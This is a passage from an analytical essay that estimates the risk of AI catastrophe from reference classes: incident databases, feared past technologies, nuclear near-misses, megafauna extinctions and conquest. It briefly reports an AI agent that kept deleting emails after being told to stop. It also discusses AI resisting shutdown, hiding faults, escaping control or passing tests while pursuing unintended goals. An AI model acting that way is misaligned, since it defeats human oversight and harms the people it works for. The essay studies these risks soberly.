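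The claim that AI has these traits is an inside view. A virus can copy itself in any host it infects, while an advanced AI system needs expensive computers that people own and can switch off, at least for now. Whether AI systems will seek power is one of the main disagreements between people with high and low estimates. Someone who already expects this will find the comparison with conquering armies convincing, but the history of armies can't show that AI systems will seek power.

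Technology's good record also depends on how one classifies disasters. Armies fought the Second World War with industrial weapons, and Europeans carried smallpox to Mexico by ship, but Steinhardt's list puts the first under wars and the second under epidemics. Many of his disasters had several causes, as when famine weakened Europeans before the Black Death. If AI helped start a war that killed a billion people, a future historian using the same categories might well list it as a war.

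### What the AI incident databases count

A record of harm done by AI itself would avoid the need for such comparisons. The longest-running public one, the AI Incident Database, counts any event in which someone alleges that an AI system played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. The OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that editors at the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022. It also reports that the OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326.

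The number of AI incidents recorded depends heavily on the counting method. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset that uses software to group news reports, contains 54,386 incidents from about 265,000 reports. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it may count later coverage of the same event as a new incident. The same paper argues that many harms go unreported, so even a database that counts some events twice probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

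The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts them by theme. There were 27 scams and impersonations, 25 influence operations, 19 errors in legal and other formal documents, and 18 incidents involving robots, vehicles and other physical systems. Another 11 concerned cyberattacks or AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf). Atherton warns against reading these numbers as rates of harm. Many of the political entries come from Kosovo because he searched its local news for older cases.

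Most of these incidents could not have killed many people. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies the database's entries, attributes about half of all reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% of incidents with autonomous vehicles had a severity rating of negligible or minor. The repository rates severity from 1 to 5, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) used 44,940 of these ratings, 30 for each incident. But nobody can use the ratings to extrapolate to a billion deaths, because they only rank incidents, and a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

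*RiskNet* contains a power law with an exponent of 2.53. The power law describes how many news reports each incident received, so it has no bearing on how many people AI might kill.

### A worked tail for AI deaths

Suppose that ten AI incidents a year each kill at least one person, a rate made up for illustration that would produce 740 fatal incidents by 2100. If the death tolls follow a power law with tail exponent α, starting at one death, the chance that a fatal incident kills at least a billion people, about 12% of humanity, is 1,000,000,000^(−α).

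| α | Chance that a fatal incident kills a billion | Chance of at least one by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 2.3% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2,700 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32 trillion | 1 in 43 billion |

Changing the exponent α by 0.1 changes the probability about eightfold. An estimate of α from ten fatal incidents would typically be off by about a third, so a true value of 0.7 could easily be estimated as 0.5 or 0.9. Those two values give probabilities that differ by a factor of about 4,000, whereas miscounting the fatal incidents by a factor of ten would change the probability at most tenfold.

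Freitas-Groff fitted several curves to deaths from the AI Incident Database and extrapolated to an incident that kills 8 billion people. The normal and log-normal curves gave a yearly chance that rounded to zero at the precision he reported. The Pareto curve, which is a power law, gave between 0.002% and 0.01% a year, depending on whether he counted only direct deaths or also indirect deaths and people repressed with the help of AI. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. He had at most a few dozen fatal incidents, and fewer than ten on a more reasonable count, and he calls AI incidents uninformative as a reference class for extinction.

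More data of the same kind wouldn't help much, because it would still come from the wrong process. A robotaxi crash can kill the people in and around the car, and even a million such crashes would provide no evidence about an incident with a billion deaths. If AI ever kills that many people, it will probably be through something absent from today's data, such as an engineered pathogen or a system that has escaped human control. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, studies how sudden jumps in the behaviour of AI systems might produce rare, extreme outcomes. He cautions that the distribution of catastrophes does not automatically follow from how the systems themselves vary.

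The incident record therefore sets no useful upper or lower limit on the chance of an AI catastrophe. The low death toll is not evidence that AI will stay safe once it is far more capable. The rise from 233 to 362 incidents doesn't show that catastrophe is near either. The databases don't record how much people use AI, so incidents could have risen even if each use became safer.

### What recent serious incidents add

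Some recent incidents resemble the feared scenarios more closely than a deepfake scam does. The AI Incident Database (2026) reported "a pronounced cluster of agentic AI incidents" in its review of February to April 2026. Atherton lists a February case in which an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta despite commands to stop. Another February entry concerns a deadly US strike on a primary school in Iran, in which reports implicated a targeting system said to use AI.

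The email case is evidence about the first of Baum's two factors, the chance of an initial failure, because it shows that an AI system can continue an action after a person tells it to stop. It provides almost no evidence about the second factor, the chance that such a failure grows into a global disaster. The school strike, if the reports are right, shows that AI can contribute to many deaths at once without escaping anyone's control. In a count like Steinhardt's, those deaths would probably count as war deaths.

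Neither kind of incident should change an estimate of the probability of catastrophe very much. We would expect agents to sometimes ignore instructions whether AI is heading for catastrophe or is merely new and unreliable. Suppose the chance of seeing such incidents by now was 95% in the first case and 80% in the second. The Bayes factor is then about 1.2, which would raise an estimate of 10% to about 12%. Someone who had thought these failures almost impossible in a safe world should raise their estimate by more.

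An AI accident that killed thousands of people would be more informative, especially if it spread by the copying or coordination that Steinhardt worries about, because the same process might also produce much larger disasters. A few such accidents would also give the curve some points between a car crash and a billion deaths. Until then, the only numbers for that range are forecasts of smaller AI disasters, which are themselves opinions about how AI will behave.

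## Feared technologies that caused no global catastrophe

Technology as a whole has a much longer record than AI, and that record looks reassuring. People have often predicted that new inventions would bring ruin, sometimes with arguments that were hard to answer, but no invention has yet caused a global catastrophe. AI is another feared invention, so it probably won't cause one either.

This argument doesn't require anyone to find a mistake in the case for AI catastrophe. Supporters of the argument can also explain why earlier fears didn't come true, and their explanations might apply to AI. New technologies usually do a little damage before they do a lot, which gives people time to redesign or regulate them. Some feared disasters also turn out to be impossible because of natural limits that the people who feared them didn't know about.

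### Four past fears

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, then working on the American atomic bomb, suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air or the sea. Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that Robert Oppenheimer, head of the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed this.

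A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region releases energy faster than it radiates energy away. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the analysis in 1946 and found that the losses exceeded the gains, even if nitrogen fused far more readily than anyone expected. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in the water and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

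Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for this number in the 1946 analysis. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the number up and that it was far too large. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute".

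Calculations indicated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

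*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that any estimate of a tiny risk must allow for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster given such a mistake is one in a thousand, the total risk is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possible mistake.

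Around 2000, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York would create "strangelets", specks of hypothetical matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists gave theoretical reasons why this would not happen. They also pointed out that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. One group used the Moon's survival to derive upper limits on the risk over the collider's ten-year run, ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion depending on their assumptions. Kent stressed that these were limits, not estimates. The true risk could be far lower, or zero. The collider then ran for more than twenty years without harm.

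The other two fears remain unresolved. In his 1955 article "Can We Survive Technology?", the mathematician John von Neumann argued that new technologies acted over ever larger areas, so misuse anywhere could endanger the whole world. He gave no deadline, so his warning hasn't been proven wrong. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, calls the article prescient and thinks a more dangerous period may begin soon, when small groups become able to design deadly viruses. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, cites sending messages to extraterrestrials as another precedent. Any dangerous consequences could take centuries to arrive.

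### Estimating a rate from zero failures

Suppose that n feared inventions each had the same unknown chance p of causing a catastrophe, and none did. The observed rate, 0 ÷ n, is a poor estimate of p because it is 0 whether n is one or a thousand. Bayesian methods avoid this problem by starting from a prior over the possible values of p. Laplace's rule treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next case is a catastrophe. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values near 0 and near 1, and gives 0.5/(n + 1).

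Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys prior to inventions that might have seemed to threaten human extinction. He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. The rates he reports imply that he counted about 81. Grouping them into distinct categories left about nine. For a third count, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk and applied that share to the past, which gave about seven.

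| | 7 harmless cases | 9 harmless cases | 81 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 11.1% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.3% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Highest rate not excluded at the 1% level | 48% | 40% | 5.5% |

The last row shows the rates at which a clean record would have only a 1% chance of occurring, from 5.5% on Freitas-Groff's longest count to 49% on his shortest. Like the collider limits, these are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. His own figures for the first fifty years after an invention run from 0.61% to 6.33%, with a weighted average of 3.94%.

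The estimate can change tenfold depending on how technologies are counted, and the historical record doesn't settle whether the musket and the machine gun are one case or two. The prior matters even more. Both rules in the table have the form a/(a + b + n), where a and b describe the prior and n is the number of cases. Laplace's rule sets a and b to 1, and the Jeffreys prior sets them to 0.5. As long as no catastrophe occurs, the record affects only n, so halving a roughly halves the estimate however long the record gets.

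Both rules start by giving the first feared invention a 50% chance of causing extinction, which hardly anyone would have believed about the first item on the timeline. Starting instead at 1 in 10,000, with a = 1 and b = 9,999, gives 1 in 10,081 after 81 harmless inventions. Freitas-Groff acknowledges the problem. He expects his estimates to be too high and suggests treating them as an upper bound, because they leave out other information, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived. The formulas also assume that someone would survive to record a failure, and whether this biases the record is a separate question.

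### Which fears belong in the count

The formulas assume that every invention has the same chance of causing disaster. Real inventions differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and the relevance of earlier ones to AI depends on whether AI's danger would come from a source they shared. No earlier invention could pursue a goal, conceal a fault from its makers or resist being switched off. One of the main reasons to expect technology to be safe is that people can notice the damage and fix it, and they may not be able to do so if advanced AI has these abilities. The weight this reference class deserves therefore depends partly on an inside view, since someone who thinks AI will remain an ordinary tool has better grounds for using it.

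Many past fears were never credible. If a nuclear explosion could not physically ignite the atmosphere, the first nuclear test, in 1945, would have left it intact whether or not powerful technologies tend to be dangerous. The harmless outcome therefore has a Bayes factor of 1, and counting it lengthens the record without adding evidence. Removing such cases might leave only a handful.

If clever people often raise false alarms about technology, an alarm about AI is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. Freitas-Groff's figures can't show how common false alarms are, because he counted inventions he could imagine fearing, not warnings people gave at the time. A proper count would include every serious warning, even those that came true on a smaller scale, and would separate fears that specialists soon rejected from those they still held after years of study. Within a few years, specialists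 in nuclear reactions had largely dismissed the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because they could calculate the energy gained and lost. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, and many AI specialists remain worried.

Other warnings led people to prevent the harm. Industry used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) widely until scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, and governments phased them out under the Montreal Protocol. Someone counting catastrophes would record CFCs as harmless. That is reasonable for forecasting what will happen with AI, since people may respond to warnings about AI too. But it doesn't show that the warnings about CFCs were false, or that people can safely ignore the next warning.

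### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent things. He holds that humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy, and he thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains none.

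Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which later made the atomic bomb possible. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have kept the secret for long, and some people would have used it to destroy cities. Szilard could not have known in advance whether nuclear weapons would be hard or easy to make.

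Even a small chance of catastrophe per invention adds up to a large risk if people keep inventing. After 81 harmless cases, Laplace's rule gives the next invention a 1.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, but it gives a 50% chance that at least one of the next 81 will. The Jeffreys prior puts that second figure at about 29%. A low estimate for AI alone would therefore be less reassuring about the total risk from future inventions.

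Past technologies would be a fair sample of future ones if they were invented in random order, but technologies generally become more powerful over time, so the dangerous ones may come late. Suppose that the first of seven feared inventions had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and that the chance doubled with each invention. There would be an 88% chance that none of the seven caused a catastrophe, compared with 100% if no technology were dangerous. Observing seven harmless cases would therefore multiply the odds of the rising trend, relative to no danger, by 0.88, which is almost no evidence against the trend. If the trend were real, the eighth invention would have a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe.

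Safety might also improve faster than the danger grows. Clancy describes economic models in which societies give up some growth for safety as they become richer. He cites evidence that rich countries have been doing this for decades, including the rising share of research spending that goes to health. The absence of a global catastrophe so far is equally compatible with this possibility.

### Nuclear weapons

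A list of feared inventions would surely include nuclear weapons. The number of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. No nuclear war has followed the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but nine states still have the weapons, so the danger isn't over and it is too early to count them as harmless.

For a continuing danger, it makes more sense to count years. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly when it tested its first bomb in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. From this record, the Jeffreys prior gives an annual chance of nuclear war of 0.64%, and Laplace's rule gives 1.3%. The record does not exclude constant rates up to about 3.8% a year at the 5% level.

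Near misses might narrow this range. The engineer Martin Hellman compares each year to the toss of a coin that has always landed on the safe side. If the coin always fell flat at once, that would suggest it is heavily weighted toward safety, but if it sometimes teetered on its edge first, it is probably less safe than the results alone suggest.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* describes one from 1960, when American early-warning systems detected the rising Moon and reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. In the Goldsboro incident, a single low-voltage switch kept a B-52's nuclear bomb from exploding in the United States, according to a declassified report.

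The number of incidents does not by itself change the estimate. With 60 incidents and no war, the Jeffreys prior gives each incident a 0.82% chance of leading to war. Multiplying that by 60 incidents in 77 years gives 0.64% a year, the same as before. The incidents add information only through judgments of how close each one came to war, and people disagree about that. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If he was right, that crisis alone would bring the average over the 77 years to between 0.4% and 0.65% a year, even if every other year had carried no risk. But the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller believe the chance of nuclear war has always been very low. On their view, the incidents show that leaders and officers reliably stop short of war.

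Published estimates differ for the same reason. The last column below assumes that the yearly chance stays constant from 2026 to 2100.

| Estimate | What it models | Yearly chance | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | A crisis like Cuba that escalates to nuclear war | 0.02% to 0.5% | 1.5% to 31% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | A false alarm that US or Russian leaders mistake for an attack | 0.9% (median) | 49% |
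| Lundgren, 2013 | Nuclear war, with near misses as evidence | 1.4% | 65% |

CRASSH's *Less Hollywood More Car Crash* reports Hellman's estimate that the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.02% to 0.5%. He treated war as the last step in a chain of events. For example, if a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis happened once every fifty years and had a 1% to 25% chance of ending in nuclear war, the yearly chance would fall in that range. Anthony Barrett and colleagues combined the rate of false alarms with the chance that leaders would respond by launching missiles. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, started with prior probabilities for several quantities that affect the risk and used Bayes' theorem to update them on the evidence.

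All of these methods need a probability for the final step to war, which nobody has observed, so Barrett and colleagues' 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7% a year. *Time to nuclear Armageddon* points out that a constant 7% is implausible because it would have given a 99% chance of a nuclear war within 70 years. The absence of such a war therefore rules out the highest rates but does little to decide between the lower estimates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that there have been too few serious nuclear crises for forecasters to calibrate themselves.

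Over the past 77 years, the yearly probabilities in the table imply a total chance of nuclear war between 1.5% and 66%. Not every such war would have killed a tenth of humanity. But if the true chance was near the upper end, nuclear weapons, one of the most important examples of a feared technology that caused no global catastrophe, belong in this group largely because of luck.

### What the record can exclude

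If each powerful invention had a 50% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that seven in a row would cause none would be 1 in 128. If each had a 90% chance, it would be 1 in ten million. The record therefore rules out the idea that powerful inventions almost always cause global catastrophes, but it is compatible with a substantial risk from each one. At a 20% chance of catastrophe per invention, seven in a row would still cause none 21% of the time.

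Most people with high estimates of AI catastrophe risk expect AI in particular to escape human control, rather than reasoning from a general rule about powerful inventions. The safety of earlier inventions is weak evidence against that expectation. It is a much stronger reason for someone who fears AI mainly because it is new and powerful to lower their estimate.

The record of feared technologies includes no global catastrophes, so it can't determine which of a wide range of priors for AI catastrophe is right. Evidence specific to AI with a Bayes factor of 1.6 would raise Freitas-Groff's highest figure, 6.33%, to 10%. Raising his lowest, 0.61%, to 10% would take a factor of 18, and starting from a prior of 1 in 10,000 would take far stronger evidence.

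## What happened when more capable species and organisations appeared

Inventions have never had goals of their own, so the people most worried about AI tend to compare it with a new species. In what the philosopher Carlsmith calls the "second species" argument, advanced AI would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that is frightening. Bostrom's version is that gorillas are stronger than people, yet their fate now depends more on people than on themselves. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses the closer case of the other minds that spoke and built technology. They last shared the planet with humans about 40,000 years ago, and they died out.

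Carlsmith himself says the argument is far from airtight. The research group AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any sense. It adds that human power may come from culture, which lets people store and share knowledge, rather than from individual brains. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith raises similar doubts but replies that AI systems could also form groups and develop technology.

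### Large mammals after humans arrived

The best-documented case is the loss of large mammals as humans spread around the world, mostly between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. In Steinhardt's review, 168 of the 493 mammal species that weighed at least 10 kg (34%) went extinct. He would have expected about 4% at the normal background rate of about one extinction per species per million years.

| Body mass | Species at the start | Species lost | Share lost |
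|---|---|---|---|
| 10–50 kg | 215 | 23 | 11% |
| 50–150 kg | 113 | 41 | 36% |
| 150–400 kg | 86 | 47 | 55% |
| 400–1,000 kg | 46 | 31 | 67% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 33 | 26 | 79% |

Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, used a different species list and found that 46 of 57 species over 1,000 kg had disappeared, but very few mammals under 10 kg had. Large animals breed slowly, so a modest amount of hunting can push deaths above births. Many of the largest also had no predators as adults and probably no defence against spears, traps and fire. Humans breed slowly too, but nobody expects AI to hunt people for food, so the link between body size and extinction has little bearing on AI.

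The regional pattern may matter more. Sub-Saharan Africa and Arabia together lost 5% of their large mammal species, southern and south-east Asia 8%, the rest of Eurasia and North Africa 23%, South America 54%, North America 66% and Australasia 67%. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared losses across 229 countries and regions and found that they were most severe where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, and least severe in sub-Saharan Africa, where humans evolved.

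The usual explanation for Africa's low extinction rate is that its animals had time to adapt while humans slowly became better hunters. But Africa may also have lost its most vulnerable species earlier, or disease may have kept human numbers down there. If gradual exposure protected African animals, then dealing with weak AI systems before strong ones might protect people, who can change their laws and habits much faster than animals evolve. Africa's low rate gives no such reassurance if its vulnerable species had already died out.

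### Humans or climate

The climate also changed a lot during this period, and researchers have argued for decades about how much that contributed to the extinctions. Steinhardt relied on a 2006 review by Koch and Barnosky. They attributed most extinctions in Eurasia to climate, nearly all of those in Australia and on most islands to humans, and those in North America mainly to humans, with climate adding to the losses.

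Svenning and colleagues find little evidence that climate played a major role in the extinctions. Earlier ice ages were about as severe but caused no comparable loss of large animals. Elephants and their relatives, for example, lived in Europe continuously for about 18 million years and disappeared only during the most recent glacial cycle. Raia, Castiglione and colleagues (2026), in *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, give climate a larger role. They agree that it cannot explain the losses alone, but think it combined with hunting to drive some species extinct.

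The cause of the extinctions is especially contentious in Australia. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* analysed 659 fossil ages and found that the losses did not follow changes in climate and came about 13,500 years after people arrived. *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* warns that comparing such dates is difficult because reliable data are rare and older events are under-represented. Archaeologists have found no sites in Australia where people clearly killed these animals. One bone that seemed to show butchery was probably already a fossil when someone cut it, according to *Australia’s First Peoples*.

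For an estimate about AI, this dispute matters less than the variation between regions. If climate caused half of the losses, the share due to humans would fall from 34% to 17%, but losses in Africa and Australasia differ by more than a factor of ten.

### Why most newcomers wipe out nothing

Most new predators do not drive their prey extinct. Steinhardt attributes this to prey evolving better defences as predators improve, and to predators starving when prey become rare, which lets the prey recover. A predator usually causes an extinction only if its prey have not adapted to it and it can live on other food when they become rare. Humans met both conditions in much of the world. They ate many kinds of plants and animals, so they could keep hunting a species after it had become rare.

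Other invaders have done much less damage. Freitas-Groff used a study of island birds, which are unusually vulnerable, to estimate that each mammal predator that people introduced raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. The estimated increase for introduced plant-eaters was zero.

Humans now threaten more species by destroying habitat than by hunting. Steinhardt grouped a sample of endangered species by cause and counted about 360 threatened by habitat destruction, 250 by invasive species and disease, 130 by hunting and fishing, and 40 by climate change, pollution and natural disasters. Most of this harm is a side effect of how people use land. People who worry about AI often expect it to harm humans in the same way, by using resources that humans need rather than by trying to kill them.

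### Other human species

When *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa, at least four other kinds of human were probably still alive: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and two small species on the islands of Flores and Luzon. All are now extinct. They are the closest precedents in one respect, because *Homo sapiens* competed with them for the same food and territory, as AI might compete with people for land and energy.

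Even if *Homo sapiens* caused the extinction of all four species, that would rule out only rates below 47%. It may not have caused them all. Raia and colleagues think that abrupt cooling may have driven several human species extinct by shrinking and breaking up their habitat and increasing competition. If we instead count every named species of *Homo*, roughly 18, and attribute only the Neanderthals' extinction to *Homo sapiens*, the rate is about 6%.

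Neanderthals and Denisovans interbred with *Homo sapiens*, and many people alive today carry some of their DNA, so whether they went extinct or were absorbed is partly a matter of definition. Interbreeding has no obvious equivalent for AI. This reference class has too few cases, and too much doubt about each, to give a useful base rate.

### Conquest

Human societies have often met others with better weapons or organisation. Conquered societies lose control by definition, but their populations have usually not died out. The Manchus ruled China for more than 250 years and Britain ruled much of India for nearly 200, and the Chinese and Indian populations remained very large.

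Conquest could still be catastrophic. Steinhardt's working notes put the death toll of the Mongol conquests at 9.3% of the world's population and that of European colonisation in the Americas at 5.2%, each spread over about two centuries. Disease caused most of the deaths in the Americas. Some peoples, such as the Beothuk of Newfoundland, disappeared entirely.

Conquerors often wanted to keep people alive for taxes, soldiers and labour. Where settlers mainly wanted land, the inhabitants often fared worse. An AI system that could do every kind of work would not need human labour, so the high survival rate under foreign rule may not apply to AI.

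Many conquered societies regained their independence, as India did in 1947. Conquest is therefore good evidence that weaker groups lose control, but much less convincing evidence for disempowerment, which has to be permanent. Conquest also shows that a difference in power can matter even when the two sides are equally intelligent.

### States and corporations

A government or large company can do things that no individual could, because it combines the work and knowledge of many people. Freitas-Groff therefore treats organisations as the only existing agents that might already count as more intelligent than a human, and asks what share of resources they control.

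His measures vary widely. Government spending equals about 44% of US GDP, and governments employ about 18% of workers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Corporations hold 54% or 63% of global assets, depending on the measure, and governments hold about 9%. He also includes the share of people who are citizens of some state, which is 99.9%. His weighted averages for the eventual share are 40% (arithmetic) and 59% (geometric). He halves both for the first fifty years because he gives half the weight to AI needing much longer to gain such a share.

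The geometric average is higher because he calculates it from odds, and 99.9% corresponds to odds of 999 to 1. With equal weights, leaving out citizenship would lower that average from about 60% to 34%. It seems best to leave it out, since citizenship doesn't give a state control of all of a person's resources.

Even the better measures exaggerate how much control individuals have lost. People own companies, run governments and receive much of what governments spend. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who hand over authority may keep effective decision rights, the power to replace whoever holds it, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Voters and shareholders often have all of these. Organisations also depend on people to do their work, so strikes, resignations and revolts can stop them. They would depend on people less if AI did the work.

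Freitas-Groff made no extinction estimate for organisations. He considered using the projected loss of 90% of minority languages and the fall in US self-employment from nearly universal before the Industrial Revolution to about 10% today. He decided these mostly showed people being absorbed into larger groups, not dying out.

### Loss of control is more common than extinction

For the first fifty years after advanced AI arrives, Freitas-Groff's figures from these classes are:

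| Class and outcome | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Capable species: share of other species driven extinct | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Capable species: share of resources captured | 5.99% | 0.014% |
| States and corporations: share of resources controlled | 20% | 29.4% |

A more detailed section of the same document gives 8.24% and 0.91% for the extinction rate in the first row, so even the calculation is uncertain by a fifth or more. Much of the range comes from whether humans count as a separate class or as one of many apes or primates. Including the other species, which caused no known extinctions, treats advanced AI as a random draw from all clever animals. Using only the human figures avoids this but selects the one species known to have had a huge effect.

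His species figures are 5.99% for loss of control and 6.69% for extinction, so they do not show that control is easier to lose than life. But the two numbers measure different things. The extinction estimates rely heavily on large mammals, which suffered most, while the resource estimates include measures such as the human share of all living matter, which is tiny because most living matter is plants.

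A comparison among large mammals is more informative. About a third of the species went extinct. Svenning and colleagues describe a genetic study of 139 surviving species that found steep population declines in more than 90% of them and significant increases in none.

Later history shows the same difference. *Circling the drain* estimates that by 2015 domesticated animals made up 76% of vertebrate biomass, humans 23% and wildlife 1%, excluding some groups, such as birds. People have recorded slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate extinctions over the past 520 years, out of tens of thousands of species. The true number is higher because some extinctions go unrecorded.

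These cases are therefore most useful for estimating how likely humans would be to die out if something more capable took control from them. If someone puts the chance of losing control to AI at 10%, applying the 34% loss of large mammals gives a 3.4% chance of extinction. Africa's rate would make it 0.5% and Australasia's 6.7%. The 10% has to come from other evidence, because these cases can't show whether AI will have interests of its own.

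People hunted large animals in South America for about 10,000 years before the last of them disappeared, while an AI catastrophe takes at most five years. Applying these rates to AI therefore also requires an assumption like Freitas-Groff's that AI would act far faster than early humans did.

### How AI differs from a new species

Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. People, by contrast, design AI systems, choose their training, test them and decide which ones to use. No displaced species could do anything like this, so it is a strong reason to expect humans to fare better than mammoths did. The nearest precedent is domestication, in which people bred wild cattle and wolves into animals that were easier to live with. But people were more capable than the animals they bred, and there is no known case of a less capable species breeding a more capable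 one.

Carlsmith also cautions that some control over how AI develops may not be enough. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet many people use contraception. Training might likewise produce AI systems that do well on every test but pursue goals their makers did not intend.

Other differences make AI more dangerous than a new species. A computer can be as large as a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull, and copying software is much easier than raising a child. AI may also not need the ecosystem that humans depend on. People need breathable air, fresh water, a tolerable climate and soil that grows food, and protecting these for themselves has also protected many other species. An AI system would need electricity, cooling and raw materials, and could in principle get them on a planet where nothing could live.

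The loss of breathable air or a habitable climate matters for extinction in particular, because living in a remote place would not protect people from it as it can from a war or an epidemic. Today's AI systems still depend on people to build chips, run power stations and repair machines, much as a predator depends on its only prey. The longer this dependence lasts after a loss of control, the more the outcome would resemble conquest. If AI could maintain itself, the extinction of Australasia's large mammals would be a closer comparison.

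## Whether our survival hides past danger

The death tolls, harmless inventions and extinctions used so far come from records that people survived to write, so they cannot include a disaster that killed everyone. This limit is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because someone must exist to observe the evidence. If it makes the past look safer than it was, base rates drawn from the past are too low, including those that seem to count against an AI catastrophe.

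### The argument for a shadow

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) raised the problem for events that would destroy or sterilise a whole planet. One example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Tegmark and Bostrom argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not show that such events are extremely rare, because observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived so far. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, the inhabitants of a very lucky planet would see no such event in their past.

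Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the idea and gave a formula for it in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening on a planet in some period and, if it happens, a 90% chance of killing all observers there. Out of 1,000 such planets, 100 have the disaster and 90 of those lose all their observers. That leaves 910 planets with observers, and only 10 of them have the disaster in their past. Observers who estimated the risk from these 910 histories would therefore put it at about 1.1%, understating the true 10% chance about ninefold.

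In general, if the disaster has probability P and kills all observers with probability Q, the chance that it happens and leaves survivors is P(1 − Q). The chance that anyone is left at all is 1 − PQ. Dividing one by the other gives:

chance that survivors have the disaster in their past = P(1 − Q) ÷ (1 − PQ)

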